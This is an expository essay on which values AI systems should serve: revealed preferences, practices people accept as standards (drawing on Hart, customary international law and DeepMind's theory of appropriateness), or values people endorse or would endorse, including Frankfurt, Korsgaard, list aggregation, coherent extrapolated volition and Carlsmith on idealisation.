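Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects AI systems to serve revealed preferences whether or not they should. Barnett (2023) argued in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that aligning AI is a different goal from making sure it is developed ethically. His thesis, which he called "mainly empirical" in a comment under that post, is that once people can align AI systems, they will use them to increase their own consumption.

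Barnett developed the point on 4 February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. He predicted that if researchers solve the main technical and coordination problems, AI systems will serve the mostly selfish preferences that living people reveal in what they do, such as how they spend their income, rather than what those people think is morally correct. For example, people might conclude after long reflection that it is wrong to hurt animals, but judged by their revealed preferences, eating meat is generally acceptable. Barnett was not recommending this outcome. He called the resulting values "a mediocre value system" and asked why anyone who cares about everyone's welfare impartially should prefer them to the values of an unaligned AI.

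Michael St. Jules objected in a reply that the passage about meat exaggerates the gap between what people do and what they endorse. He wrote that most people probably think eating meat is fine, and that what they would think after long reflection is not what they value now. He added that moral views affect companies through laws, boycotts and campaigns as well as through shopping. For example, many companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs, even though consumers buy few of them. An observer who looked only at egg sales would miss the preferences people revealed by campaigning.

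Ryan Greenblatt accepted that the outcome would resemble giving everyone alive a great deal of money, but doubted that "primarily selfish" described it well. He suggested that billionaires spend perhaps 10% of their income on altruism, and thought even that share could do a lot of good. Barnett answered that the selfish 90% can do active harm, as when demand for cheap meat sustains factory farms. Greenblatt expected such side effects to matter less as technology advances, since the cheapest way to make meat would very likely end up involving no animal suffering.

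None of the three says that buying meat gives anyone a reason to supply it. They disagree about what people value, what AI systems will do with those values and how good the results will be. Someone who thinks revealed preferences have authority needs a further argument, and it has to meet several objections.

### Choices and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Amartya Sen have both argued that choices alone do not reveal preferences. Hausman's main point is that we cannot infer what someone wants from a choice unless we know what they believe they are choosing. His example is Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. An observer who assumed he knew she was alive would conclude that he preferred death to a life with her.

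This problem may be manageable in familiar settings. The shopper can read the price of bread, and the commuters have probably learned how long each journey takes. But an AI system that infers values from clicks or medical decisions will often be relying on choices made by people who misunderstand their options.

Another reply is to define preference as choice, which removes the need for assumptions about belief. But under this definition nobody can fail to get what they prefer, so a planner would have nothing to improve. As niplav points out, unless we assume some irrationality, we could say that all people are perfectly fulfilling their preferences at every moment.

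So researchers need a theory of error, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one that treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention, and gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. But they describe the resulting preferences as reflecting how we would act if we were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". If that is the standard, somebody has to decide what counts as thoughtful and informed, and revealed preference loses its advantage over theories that require such a judgment.

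### Options and other people

Sen also argued that what a person picks can depend on what else is available. A polite guest might leave the last apple in the bowl but take the same apple if there were two. On the simplest reading, she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. Her choices make sense once we know she doesn't want to take the last one, but a record of who ate which fruit does not include that reason.

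Other people's behaviour limits the options too. The commuters in the town have only chosen how to travel on roads full of other people's cars, so their choices don't reveal whether they would pick a town full of buses. An experiment suggests that some social media users are in a similar position.

A defender can answer that the choices do reveal a preference for shorter journeys, and that a planner who serves this preference will plan for buses. That is sensible, but it requires the planner to know how traffic works and to know that the commuters care only about time. It also leads to a town where none of the 1,000 commuters drives, although all of them chose to. On this reading, choosing a car has no authority and is evidence of a preference, which the planner weighs along with everything else.

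### Whose choices count for more

When observers infer what a population wants from its spending, they count rich people's preferences more heavily. Suppose ten villagers would each spend their last £20 to keep a clinic open, while one wealthy resident would spend £300 on a marina. The observers would conclude that the population prefers the marina, by £300 to £200. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a tension between weighting the sides of a disagreement by their power and by their numbers, and compares it to the debate in economics over efficiency and equity.

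Income also affects what a choice reveals. The Swiss travellers in the cost group had incomes about 9% below the sample average. Some of them may care about comfort as much as anyone else but have less money to spend on it. A railway that took their choices at face value might conclude that they care less about comfort and offer them crowded trains.

One solution is to count people instead of pounds, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do when they average the fit over travellers. This seems fairer, but counting each person equally is a moral principle that researchers bring to the data, since nothing in the choices requires it. It also discards information about how much each person cares. The villagers who would give up their last £20 count for no more than neighbours who are almost indifferent.

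### Preferences as a target for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aligning AI with preferences, even a single person's. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct these rankings from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty. An AI system that learns the ranking without the reasons may extend it to new situations in ways the person would reject. For instance, if someone takes the train because she is afraid of flying, a system that records only a preference for trains might book her a two-day rail trip to a city she could reach by ferry in an afternoon.

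They also argue that some preferences are incomplete. A person might have to choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If she has to pick one, an observer will record a preference she doesn't have. A utility function can't represent her position, because it gives every option a number and so makes any two options comparable.

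Because preferences also change over time and between contexts, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. They present the paper as a broad research agenda and say they do not aim to settle any single point.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that negotiation brings back the problem of whose judgement counts, and that people who negotiate well may still describe themselves inaccurately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from choices can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. Booking a train may be such a task, since most travellers will accept a price for half an hour of their time. A road plan is harder because it can shorten some residents' journeys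 while polluting other residents' air, and people do not agree to a rate of exchange between the two by driving.

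## The case for following practices that people accept as standards

On this view, a regularity in a population's conduct can bind people without a vote, provided that they treat it as a standard. Driving to work doesn't meet this condition, because a commuter who drives takes no position on how her neighbours ought to travel. But suppose passengers at a bus station queue every morning, complain when somebody walks to the front, and apologise if they push in by mistake. A visitor seems to have a reason to join the back of the queue, even though nobody voted on it, and so does an AI system that reserves seats for a client.

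### Habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished habits from accepted rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was criticising John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who defined law as the orders of a sovereign, backed by threats. Austin's sovereign is someone whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody else. In the fourth chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart asks whether habits of obedience can explain how authority passes from one legislator to the next. Suppose a king dies after a long reign and his eldest son issues an order the following morning. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the son, but in most monarchies he already has the right to make law, because people accept a rule about who succeeds.

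Most members of a group behave in the same way whether they share a habit or follow a rule. According to Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Hart thought that people who have a rule also see the behaviour as a standard for everybody, criticise those who break it, and regard that criticism as justified. If most people in a country drink tea at breakfast merely out of habit, nobody rebukes the person who drinks coffee. People can even share a habit, such as saying "um", without noticing it or thinking that they should do it.

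Hart called this attitude of acceptance the internal point of view. As Shapiro reads him, someone who accepts that men should take off their hats in church intends to do so, criticises men who don't, doesn't object when others criticise them, and says things like "you ought to take off your hat". In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart concludes that no combination of orders, obedience, habits and threats yields the idea of a rule.

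By these tests, "the town wants to drive" describes a habit, since the commuters don't scold people who take the bus. Even if they did, their rule would be that residents ought to drive, and a planner who built bus lanes wouldn't break it. A practice can bind the planner only if people also hold planners to a standard, for example by insisting that road plans provide for cars.

### Prediction and the participant's point of view

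The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes took a very different view of law in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*. *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture marking its centenary, sums up his view in four related ideas. The first is that "the law" means "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". The second is that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a bad man would, caring only about the material consequences that this knowledge lets him predict. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, thinks later readers have made Holmes into too orthodox a theorist, and that his taste for radical rhetoric led him to claim more than he meant to establish. Still, Holmes's prediction theory is the closest legal counterpart to the idea that a population's values are whatever best predicts its behaviour.

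Hart objected that people can have an obligation even when they are unlikely to be punished for ignoring it. A man who has fled abroad may be certain that no court will ever reach him, but he still has a legal obligation to pay his fine. If having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for ignoring it, that would be a contradiction. Judges are another difficulty for Holmes, because a judge can't find out what the law requires by predicting her own decision. Notes for an MIT OpenCourseWare class include the question of how a judge's ruling could be a prediction of what that same judge will do.

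Prediction also leaves out how people use a rule. Hart imagines an observer who records how drivers behave at traffic lights but ignores what they think. The observer treats a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't.

A better observer could predict the criticism too. Shapiro points out that Hart, as a theorist, described rules from the outside but took people's attitudes into account. An AI system could do the same. It might ascribe acceptance of a rule to a population because doing so predicts who will rebuke whom, and for what. Segatti's *The Problem with Hart's Habits* goes further and looks to David Hume for a conception of habit that would survive Hart's critique. So the contrast with Holmes doesn't show that a predictive account must leave out acceptance. But someone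 who reports that "they have a rule here about hats" need not accept the rule, and the report may or may not give her a reason to take her hat off.

### Why acceptance would bind anyone

Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter, whom Shapiro quotes, argue that people cannot make a rule a source of reasons just by treating it as one. Shapiro agrees, but denies that Hart tried to show otherwise. In his view, Hart wanted to explain how legal thought and talk make sense, and left open whether anyone really ought to do what the law requires. Acceptance in Hart's sense doesn't require moral approval. A judge may apply the rules only to collect her salary, and people may accept a rule out of deference to tradition while half-realising that it is morally objectionable.

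Anyone who argues that practices have authority therefore needs another premise. One candidate is the need to coordinate, which can give people a reason to follow a practice whether or not anyone accepts it as a standard. A tourist in Britain should drive on the left because the British do, and she would have the same reason if they kept left out of blind habit.

Fairness gives acceptance a larger role. In a 1955 essay, Hart argued that when people restrict their own freedom under shared rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. The passengers at the bus station refrain from pushing forward on the understanding that others will too, and someone who jumps the queue exploits their restraint. This explains why they have a complaint and not merely a disappointed expectation. The reason to comply is content-independent, so if the passengers took numbered tickets instead,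 a visitor should take a ticket. But it applies only if the visitor benefits from the practice and the practice is reasonably fair.

### Customary international law

States have no common legislature, so international lawyers have long needed a test for when a practice becomes binding. Each state is highly organised, but together they are rather like a population. Some of their obligations come from treaties and others from custom, which can bind a state that has signed no relevant treaty.

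The best-known statement of the test is in the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, which gives each point to the state with the nearest coast. Germany's coast bends inwards, so this method would have left it with a small share. A 1958 convention provided for equidistance unless the states concerned had agreed otherwise or special circumstances applied, but Germany had signed but not ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued, among other things, that equidistance had since become custom.

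The Court rejected this argument. It required state practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests the rule specially affected. The two countries could point to about fifteen boundaries that followed equidistance. More than half of the states involved had joined the convention or soon would, so they were presumably just applying it. The Court saw no basis for inferring that the others thought custom required them to follow equidistance.

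The International Court of Justice held that a settled practice becomes customary international law only if states also act in a way that is "evidence of a belief that this practice is rendered obligatory" by law, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The Court contrasted this with diplomatic ceremony, which states observe almost without fail, but out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. An observer could predict with great confidence that a government will lay out a red carpet at the airport, but a government that didn't would break no law.

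The UN General Assembly's resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018) annexes conclusions by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. To establish a rule of custom under these conclusions, a lawyer must show that there is a general practice and that states accept it as law. Each needs separate evidence, so the lawyer can't infer acceptance from the behaviour alone. A state's silence can count as acceptance, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

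If a custom becomes law only when states believe that the law already requires it, the first states to follow it seem to be mistaken. One reply is that they are proposing a standard, which becomes law once enough others agree. Consent may also partly explain why customs bind states. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a state that objects while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is generally not bound by it. But consent cannot be the full explanation, because international lawyers usually regard newly independent states as bound by customs that formed before those states existed.

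States explain their actions in diplomatic notes, court pleadings and official statements, so their beliefs about law are comparatively easy to find. Users of a video platform leave millions of records of what they watched, but very few of what they think anyone should watch or recommend. An AI system that has only the viewing records therefore has evidence of what users do, but almost no evidence of which practices they accept as standards.

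### Appropriateness as a guide for AI systems

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, would have AI systems learn from approval and disapproval as well as from conduct. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* starts from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. They define a sanction as anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval, from gossip to a car horn. On their account, behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, or discourages the alternative, among strangers across a whole society. They reserve the word "norm" for these society-wide cases, but smaller groups can have their own standards.

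Mathew and Boyd studied the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. Participants heard stories about a warrior who had contributed nothing to a raid. They were more willing to criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or stop him marrying their daughter if he was a coward than if he was unskilled. Since neither man had contributed, participants were apparently punishing the breach of a standard.

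The theory of Leibo and colleagues explains individual decisions entirely in terms of prediction. It models a person as something like a language model with a memory. She works out what kind of situation she is in and what kind of person she is, predicts what such a person does in such a situation, and does it. If Alice is hungry and likes apples, she will probably take the apple on the table. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will probably take the banana. In one version of the example the question is what Alice *will* do next, and in another it is what she *should* do, but the model answers both by generating a likely continuation.

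This account represents the effect of a sanction as a change in probability. The probability that someone does *a* in a given situation when her memory is *m* is *p*(*a* | *m*), and *m*′ is the same memory except that somebody disapproved when *a* was done before. She is sensitive to the sanction if *p*(*a* | *m*′) < *p*(*a* | *m*). She need not have been its target, since people also learn from gossip about others. The probability of a population's joint behaviour is the product of its members' probabilities. If 100 people each have a 99% chance of playing their part in a pattern, they all do so only about 37% of the time. Leibo and colleagues make the pattern easier to satisfy by counting any action with a similar enough meaning.

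The theory includes only part of Hart's idea of acceptance. People in it criticise one another and cite laws and proverbs as reasons. But a norm requires only that disapproval be regular and sustained by precedent, whereas Hart also required people to see the disapproval as justified. Suppose everyone in a street tuts at neighbours who hang washing outdoors, because people there have always tutted at it, and nobody thinks the tutting is warranted. If this happened across the country, Leibo and colleagues would call it a norm, but Hart would not call it a rule. Leibo and colleagues also hold that someone who calls an action moral asserts that the community approves of it. For Hart, a person who says "you ought to" normally expresses her own acceptance of a standard, and she could say it even if she knew that most of her neighbours disagreed.

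Leibo and colleagues propose that communities and app developers adapt a general model to their own standards, while the company that provides it maintains basic safeguards. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in technical support. The researchers also propose that the systems keep learning from users' reactions. They think a button for registering disapproval would miss too much nuance, so they suggest training the systems on approval and disapproval detected in what users write, and on signs such as a user ending the conversation.

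In the successor paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a political argument for following accepted practices. They argue that conventions and institutions allow people who disagree deeply to live together, and that AI systems provoke conflict when they ignore those conventions and institutions. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information. They want AI systems that take context into account and keep adapting, that communities can customise, and that are governed by many overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators.

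The value of peace gives a reason, within limits, to follow a community's norms whatever they are, but that reason doesn't depend on people accepting the norms. Leibo and colleagues say that social order can rest on perceived legitimacy, coercion, self-interest or inertia, and that a society can function even when many people only behave as if they agree with its rules. A planner who cared only about avoiding conflict would have as much reason to respect a norm that people resent as one they accept, if both kept the peace equally well.

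### Unjust practices

Slave-owning societies had rules about slavery, and many people accepted them in Hart's sense. They criticised those who helped slaves to escape, and thought the criticism justified. If acceptance were enough to give a rule authority, a visitor would have had some reason to return a runaway slave.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the example and say that what is appropriate does not always match what is morally good. In the later paper they answer the charge of relativism by comparing norms to patches in a quilt, which can differ in pattern as long as the stitching is sound. They add that some widely held condemnations, such as those of war crimes, protect coexistence itself. But slavery lasted for centuries in many places, so stability does not rule it out, and for much of that time there was no wider condemnation to appeal to.

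The fairness argument handles slavery better. Enslaved people bore the burdens of the practice and got none of the benefits that might have given them a reason to comply, and the visitor doesn't owe the owners any help in maintaining it. A defender of practices can therefore say that acceptance creates reasons only within limits, and that slavery falls outside them. But fairness sets those limits, so a planner has to judge whether a practice is fair before deferring to it.

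Less visible injustices are harder for an AI system to catch. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and others showing that women volunteer for thankless tasks more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and are more likely to agree. An office assistant that learned from this pattern would ask a woman to take the minutes. Hart's distinction helps a little, because few people would defend "women should take the minutes" as a standard. But colleagues may react more coldly to a woman who refuses than to a man who does, and so enforce a rule they would all disown.

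### Practices that rest on fear

Someone held at gunpoint has no obligation to hand over money, and Hart thought that a practice resting only on threats would likewise create no obligation. Real practices are harder to classify, because people can also criticise others out of fear. Suppose a government punishes people who stay away from its rallies, and also those who fail to denounce absent neighbours. Attendance will be high, people will say that everyone ought to attend, and nobody will object when absentees are criticised, so the practice will look accepted to an outsider. An AI system that learned from sanctions would learn that attending is appropriate, and Leibo and colleagues concede that norms can suppress the conversations that would reveal how unpopular a regime is. A practice can also persist without threats from those in power if people misjudge what their neighbours think.

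Coercion doesn't always count against a rule, though. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), federal authorities had to enforce the decision in places where many white residents and officials rejected it. If authority came from local acceptance, segregation would have had the stronger claim in those places. The case for integration rested on the injustice of segregation and the authority of the Court. Also, it was mostly white people who accepted segregation, while many Black residents complied because of what would happen if they didn't.

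### Whose acceptance counts

Hart's own theory allows a legal system to exist even if very few people accept its standards. It requires only that people generally obey the system's rules, from whatever motive, and that officials accept the standards by which they identify and apply the law. In an extreme case, only the officials would take the internal point of view. Hart called such a society "deplorably sheeplike", but saw no reason to deny that it had law.

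As Gardner explains in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, the rule that settles what counts as law is itself a custom, which officials, mainly judges, make through their accumulated acts. Hart's example was the British rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Yet officials may not all accept quite the same rule. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which British officials varied considerably in how far they accepted the one Hart described, and some felt bound by parts of international law regardless of what Parliament decided.

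The concession does not weaken Hart's account, because he was asking when a legal system exists. It is more of a problem for anyone who derives authority over a population from acceptance, because the people who accept a rule may be a small minority of those who live under it. The same is true of customary international law, where opinio juris is the belief of states, and a government can hold it on behalf of millions of citizens who have never heard of the rule.

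AI systems that learn from sanctions would have their own selection problem, because the users who complain most would have the most influence and many others would leave the complaining to them. Leibo and colleagues want the users who sanction a system to be representative of all its users, and note that social media, by promoting outrage, can make a faction look unanimous. They also cite an experiment in which a committed minority of around 25% was enough to switch a whole group to a new convention.

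Sometimes two groups accept different standards for the same conduct. Leibo and colleagues describe a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour on which drivers expect one another to do 75, and honk at those who don't. A self-driving car that learned from the honking would break the law, and one that kept to the limit would annoy almost everyone around it. Outnumbering the legislators doesn't give the drivers the right to set the limit.

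## The case that only endorsed values have authority

A driver who honks at slower cars may later be ashamed of it. If she regards her impatience as a fault, a self-driving car that learned from her honking would serve an attitude she disowns. One response is that an attitude has authority only if the person who has it endorses it, meaning she approves of being guided by it. Records of what people buy, do or complain about would then never be enough to show which of their attitudes anyone should serve.

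The argument starts with the individual because the philosophers who developed the idea of endorsement were mostly asking when a person acts freely or governs herself.

### Wanting, valuing and endorsing

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it. Frankfurt calls these first-order desires because they are about what to do. The addict also has a second-order desire, which is about his first-order desires. He wants his wish to abstain to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. If the craving wins, the addict can say that he took the drug against his will, even though the craving was also his.

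Frankfurt compares an unwilling addict, who wants his desire to resist the drug to win, with a "wanton" addict, who has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. He thinks animals and young children are also wantons. The two addicts may take the same doses on the same days, so an observer with only that record could predict both equally well without learning that one of them wants to resist.

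In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without seeing any value in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that he would describe, when calm and honest with himself, as part of a good and defensible life. Watson holds that an action is unfree when a person's own motives prevent him from getting what he most values.

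Michael Bratman thinks that judgements about what is good leave too much undecided. Someone may believe that a life devoted to music and a life devoted to politics would both be good, and still have to choose one. Bratman thinks people settle such questions by adopting policies about which desires to count as reasons when deciding what to do. For example, a woman might adopt a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge. Bratman thinks the policy represents where she stands because it connects her plans over months and years, and such connections are part of what makes her the same person over time.

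Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. She argues that once they ask, the desire, however strong, gives them a reason only if they can endorse acting on it in light of what she calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as parent, citizen or friend.

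These accounts can conflict over the same person. Suppose a man judges that he ought to give up smoking but decides, without regret, to keep smoking. On Watson's original account, his smoking doesn't express his values, but it may well be his policy in Bratman's sense. Watson later accepted that people sometimes embrace a course of action wholeheartedly without thinking it best.

### The regress

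If the addict's craving lacks authority because it is only a desire, his desire to be rid of it seems to lack authority for the same reason. A man from a strict family might love dancing and wish he didn't. He may also wish he could stop disapproving of himself, since he thinks the disapproval is just a product of his upbringing. The wish to stop disapproving is of a higher order than the disapproval, but this only means that one is about the other. If the wish has authority only when a further desire endorses it, that desire needs endorsement too, and so on without end.

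Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the regress by identifying decisively with one of his desires. Watson objected that this merely forbids anyone to ask the next question (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Frankfurt then compared the person to someone checking a sum. She could go on checking for ever, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she is confident that another check would give the same result. In the 1990s he added that the person must be satisfied with the desire, meaning that he has no inclination to change how things stand. Satisfaction isn't a further attitude, so nothing has to endorse it. Peeters accepts that both replies stop the regress, but argues that neither gives sufficient grounds for calling someone a person. Satisfaction is also easy to produce in the wrong way, because exhaustion, sedatives or long habit can leave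 people with no inclination to change anything.

Watson's own answer is that values are judgements about what is worth doing, which people support with reasons, rather than a higher layer of desire. But if these judgements have authority because they tend to identify what is worth doing, endorsement starts to look like evidence of what is worth doing. Bratman avoids this by appealing to how policies organise a person's life over time. That may explain why a policy belongs to someone without showing that it has authority, because a cult recruit can organise her whole life around a policy the cult trained into her.

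Korsgaard argues that the questions end with something that anyone who acts for reasons must value. People need reasons because they are reflective, so in taking anything as a reason they treat their own humanity as valuable. She also argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so people must value other people's humanity too. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected with the example of a Mafioso who reflects carefully and endorses his code of strength and honour. The Mafioso seems to pass the test when he concludes that he must kill somebody. Korsgaard replied that he does have an obligation to his code, but that a deeper obligation requires him to give up the role. Critics doubt that reflection alone would reveal the deeper obligation to him.

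### From self-government to other people's reasons

A complete answer to the regress would establish only which attitudes are truly a person's own. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, asks why we should be interested in that. If only those attitudes are to have normative authority, the answer has to be that other people have a reason to act on them that they don't have for acting on her other attitudes.

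Respect for self-government could supply that reason. Suppose a gambler asks his bank's AI assistant to block payments to casinos, and later tries to make one. His craving predicts his behaviour better than his request does, but the assistant should follow the request. The reason is content-independent, because the assistant should also have applied a limit of £50 a month if he had asked for that instead.

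The gambler endorsed a value, but he also gave an instruction. If the assistant had inferred from his messages to his sister that he disapproved of his gambling, and had blocked his payments without asking, he could reasonably have complained. Some decisions also have authority even though the person disowns the desire behind them. If a patient refuses an operation because of a fear of needles that she despises in herself, the surgeon still must not operate.

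The patient probably does endorse having the final say over her own body, but even then her decision has the authority, and her endorsement matters only indirectly. These cases still allow a more modest claim, that where nobody has made a decision, others have more reason to respect the attitudes people endorse than the ones they disown. Populations usually haven't made decisions, so this is the claim worth applying to them.

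### Three ways for a population to endorse a value

If we treat the commuting town as a single subject, it is a wanton, because it drives every morning but has no attitude towards its driving. Someone who thinks only endorsed values have authority therefore has to start with the individual commuters, and can do so in three ways.

The simplest account is that a population endorses a value when most of its members endorse it for themselves. Asking commuters what they endorse already improves on relying on the record of their journeys. If a planner asked them whether they approve of being guided by a wish for shorter journeys, presumably they would all say yes. If asked whether they approve of driving, they might say that it makes sense as long as everyone else drives. None of them would approve of the resulting traffic.

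But a person's endorsement of a value gives it authority only over her own life. Suppose 600 of the commuters endorse getting to work quickly, while the other 400 would accept a longer journey in exchange for quieter streets. The 600 don't gain a say over what the 400 should put up with just by endorsing their own priorities. The fact that most commuters endorse faster journeys shows that the town should provide them only if majorities may decide for everybody, and the commuters' endorsements don't include that principle.

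The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offers a more demanding account, on which members endorse a value together. Her standard example is two people out for a walk. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to rebuke him, which she wouldn't be if they just happened to be walking side by side. Gilbert explains this by their joint commitment to walk together. People create a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and all of them know it. None of them can then cancel it alone. On this account, people share a value when they are jointly committed to upholding it as a body, even if few of them hold it privately.

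The commuters have no joint commitment to driving, because someone who switches to the bus lets nobody down. If all 1,000 met and promised one another to take the bus from Monday, each could still save almost ten minutes by driving, but the others would then be entitled to object. Gilbert thinks that populations of strangers can also form such commitments, as long as their readiness to commit is common knowledge.

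A joint commitment binds the people who made it. The planner was not one of them and so needs a further reason to respect it, perhaps that it is wrong to obstruct people in something they have undertaken together. Gilbert also holds that people can owe each other conformity to a joint commitment that they entered under pressure, or whose aim is wicked, so an outsider has to ask how they came to make it and what it is for. Once the commuters can make promises as a body, they have begun to acquire a shared way of making decisions and to become an organised group, and the planner then has a better guide than an ascribed value.

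The remaining option is to ask what the members would endorse if they thought about it properly. All 1,000 commuters would give the same answer if they were shown the effect of each extra car, because they care only about time. The question is harder to answer for most populations, because people care about several things and disagree about them.

### Endorsements that do not add up

A planner asks three residents about a road. Each has thought about the question carefully and stands by the answers.

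| | The road should have a cycle lane (*p*) | The road should keep its parking (*q*) | The road should have both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident is consistent, but the majority view is inconsistent in the way List describes for aggregate attitudes. If the planner follows the majority on each feature, the road will have a cycle lane and parking, and two of the three residents will reject it. If the planner asks about the combination first, the majority will reject it, but each feature will still have majority support, so the planner won't learn which one to drop.

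List and Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority rule doesn't remove the problem. No rule always gives a complete and consistent set of collective answers if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all people alike, and settles every proposition in the same way from people's views on it. A planner can avoid this by giving up one of these conditions, for instance by putting only the separate features to a vote and deducing the rest, but whoever chooses which condition to give up affects what the population turns out to endorse.

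The gap can widen as the list gets longer. If 90% of people endorse each of ten principles, there may still be nobody who endorses all ten, because each tenth of the population may reject a different one. If a charter of humanity's values included every principle that 90% of people endorse, it could be that nobody accepts the whole charter.

Unanimity would prevent this. If everyone accepts *p* and everyone accepts *q*, then everyone who reasons consistently accepts *p and q*. But large populations agree unanimously on very little, which is one reason philosophers have hoped that people would agree on more if they thought longer or knew more.

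### What people would endorse

David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) bases a theory of value on that sort of question. Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it, so a thoughtful addict may desire the effects of his drug without valuing them. For Lewis, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means having imagined it as fully as possible. To compare the two versions of the town, a commuter would have to imagine each in detail, including the noise, the wait at the bus stop in January and the half-hour alone in the car. She might then value something that the figures on journey times don't measure.

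Lewis's "we" is a population, and he saw that its members might respond differently. If they did, some things would be values for some people and not for others. He also conceded that dispositions of this kind may only imperfectly deserve to be called values, because people tend to think that what is good could not have been otherwise, while human dispositions could have been different.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard as the goal of a very powerful AI system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had developed further together. In Yudkowsky's simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B. In harder cases, the system would be more cautious where it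 couldn't predict a person's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes contradicted one another, or where they would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. It would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree.

Fred's case is easy because he already has a settled aim and is mistaken only about a fact. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that people find idealisation attractive partly because they think of cases like this, but that its main task is to turn a real person's conflicting attitudes into a coherent set of values. The method chosen for doing this partly determines which values result.

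Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Whether the ideal version of her would endorse egoism depends on whether that version has read the novel. She now considers the book brainwashing, though she would call it an insight after reading it. The order in which she reads books or has experiences might matter as well. Carlsmith also pictures a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand. It isn't obvious that he should defer to this being instead of creating a field of happy puppies.

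Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which method is right. The first is to pick a method that is best regardless of what the person thinks, but there seems to be no neutral reason to prefer vivid imagination to cool detachment, or a simple theory to a strong intuition. The second is to use the method she favours now, but she may be torn between methods or mistaken about them. Relying on her current views about method also gives them an unexplained priority over everything else she cares about, the same objection Watson made to Frankfurt. The third is to use the method she would favour if idealised, but that is circular, since a brainwashed person might well endorse the brainwashing.

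The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that values depend on attitudes should idealise them at all. We trust a person with a good watch about the time because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If there is no independent truth about what is valuable, we can't justify preferring better-informed attitudes by saying that they are more likely to match it.

Different methods may still agree on many questions. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. In the town, almost any method would probably rule out a plan that lengthened everybody's journey for no benefit. The methods are more likely to diverge on questions that currently divide people. Most residents might favour buses after seeing the traffic figures, but not after trying each system for a month. A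 month of public debate might favour whichever side had the better speakers.

Carlsmith concludes that a person should treat her possible ideal selves as advisers and choose for herself which to trust. A population can't do this unless it has some way of choosing. Without one, whoever runs the idealisation chooses for it.

An AI system that acts on what people would endorse also relies on a prediction. It ascribes to them a value that explains what they would say under certain conditions, just as an observer of the town ascribes a value that explains where commuters drive. The observer can check the prediction against tomorrow's traffic, but the AI system can't check its own against fully informed commuters, whom nobody will ever observe. The actual commuters also haven't approved anything, which is the objection Ronald Dworkin raised to hypothetical consent.

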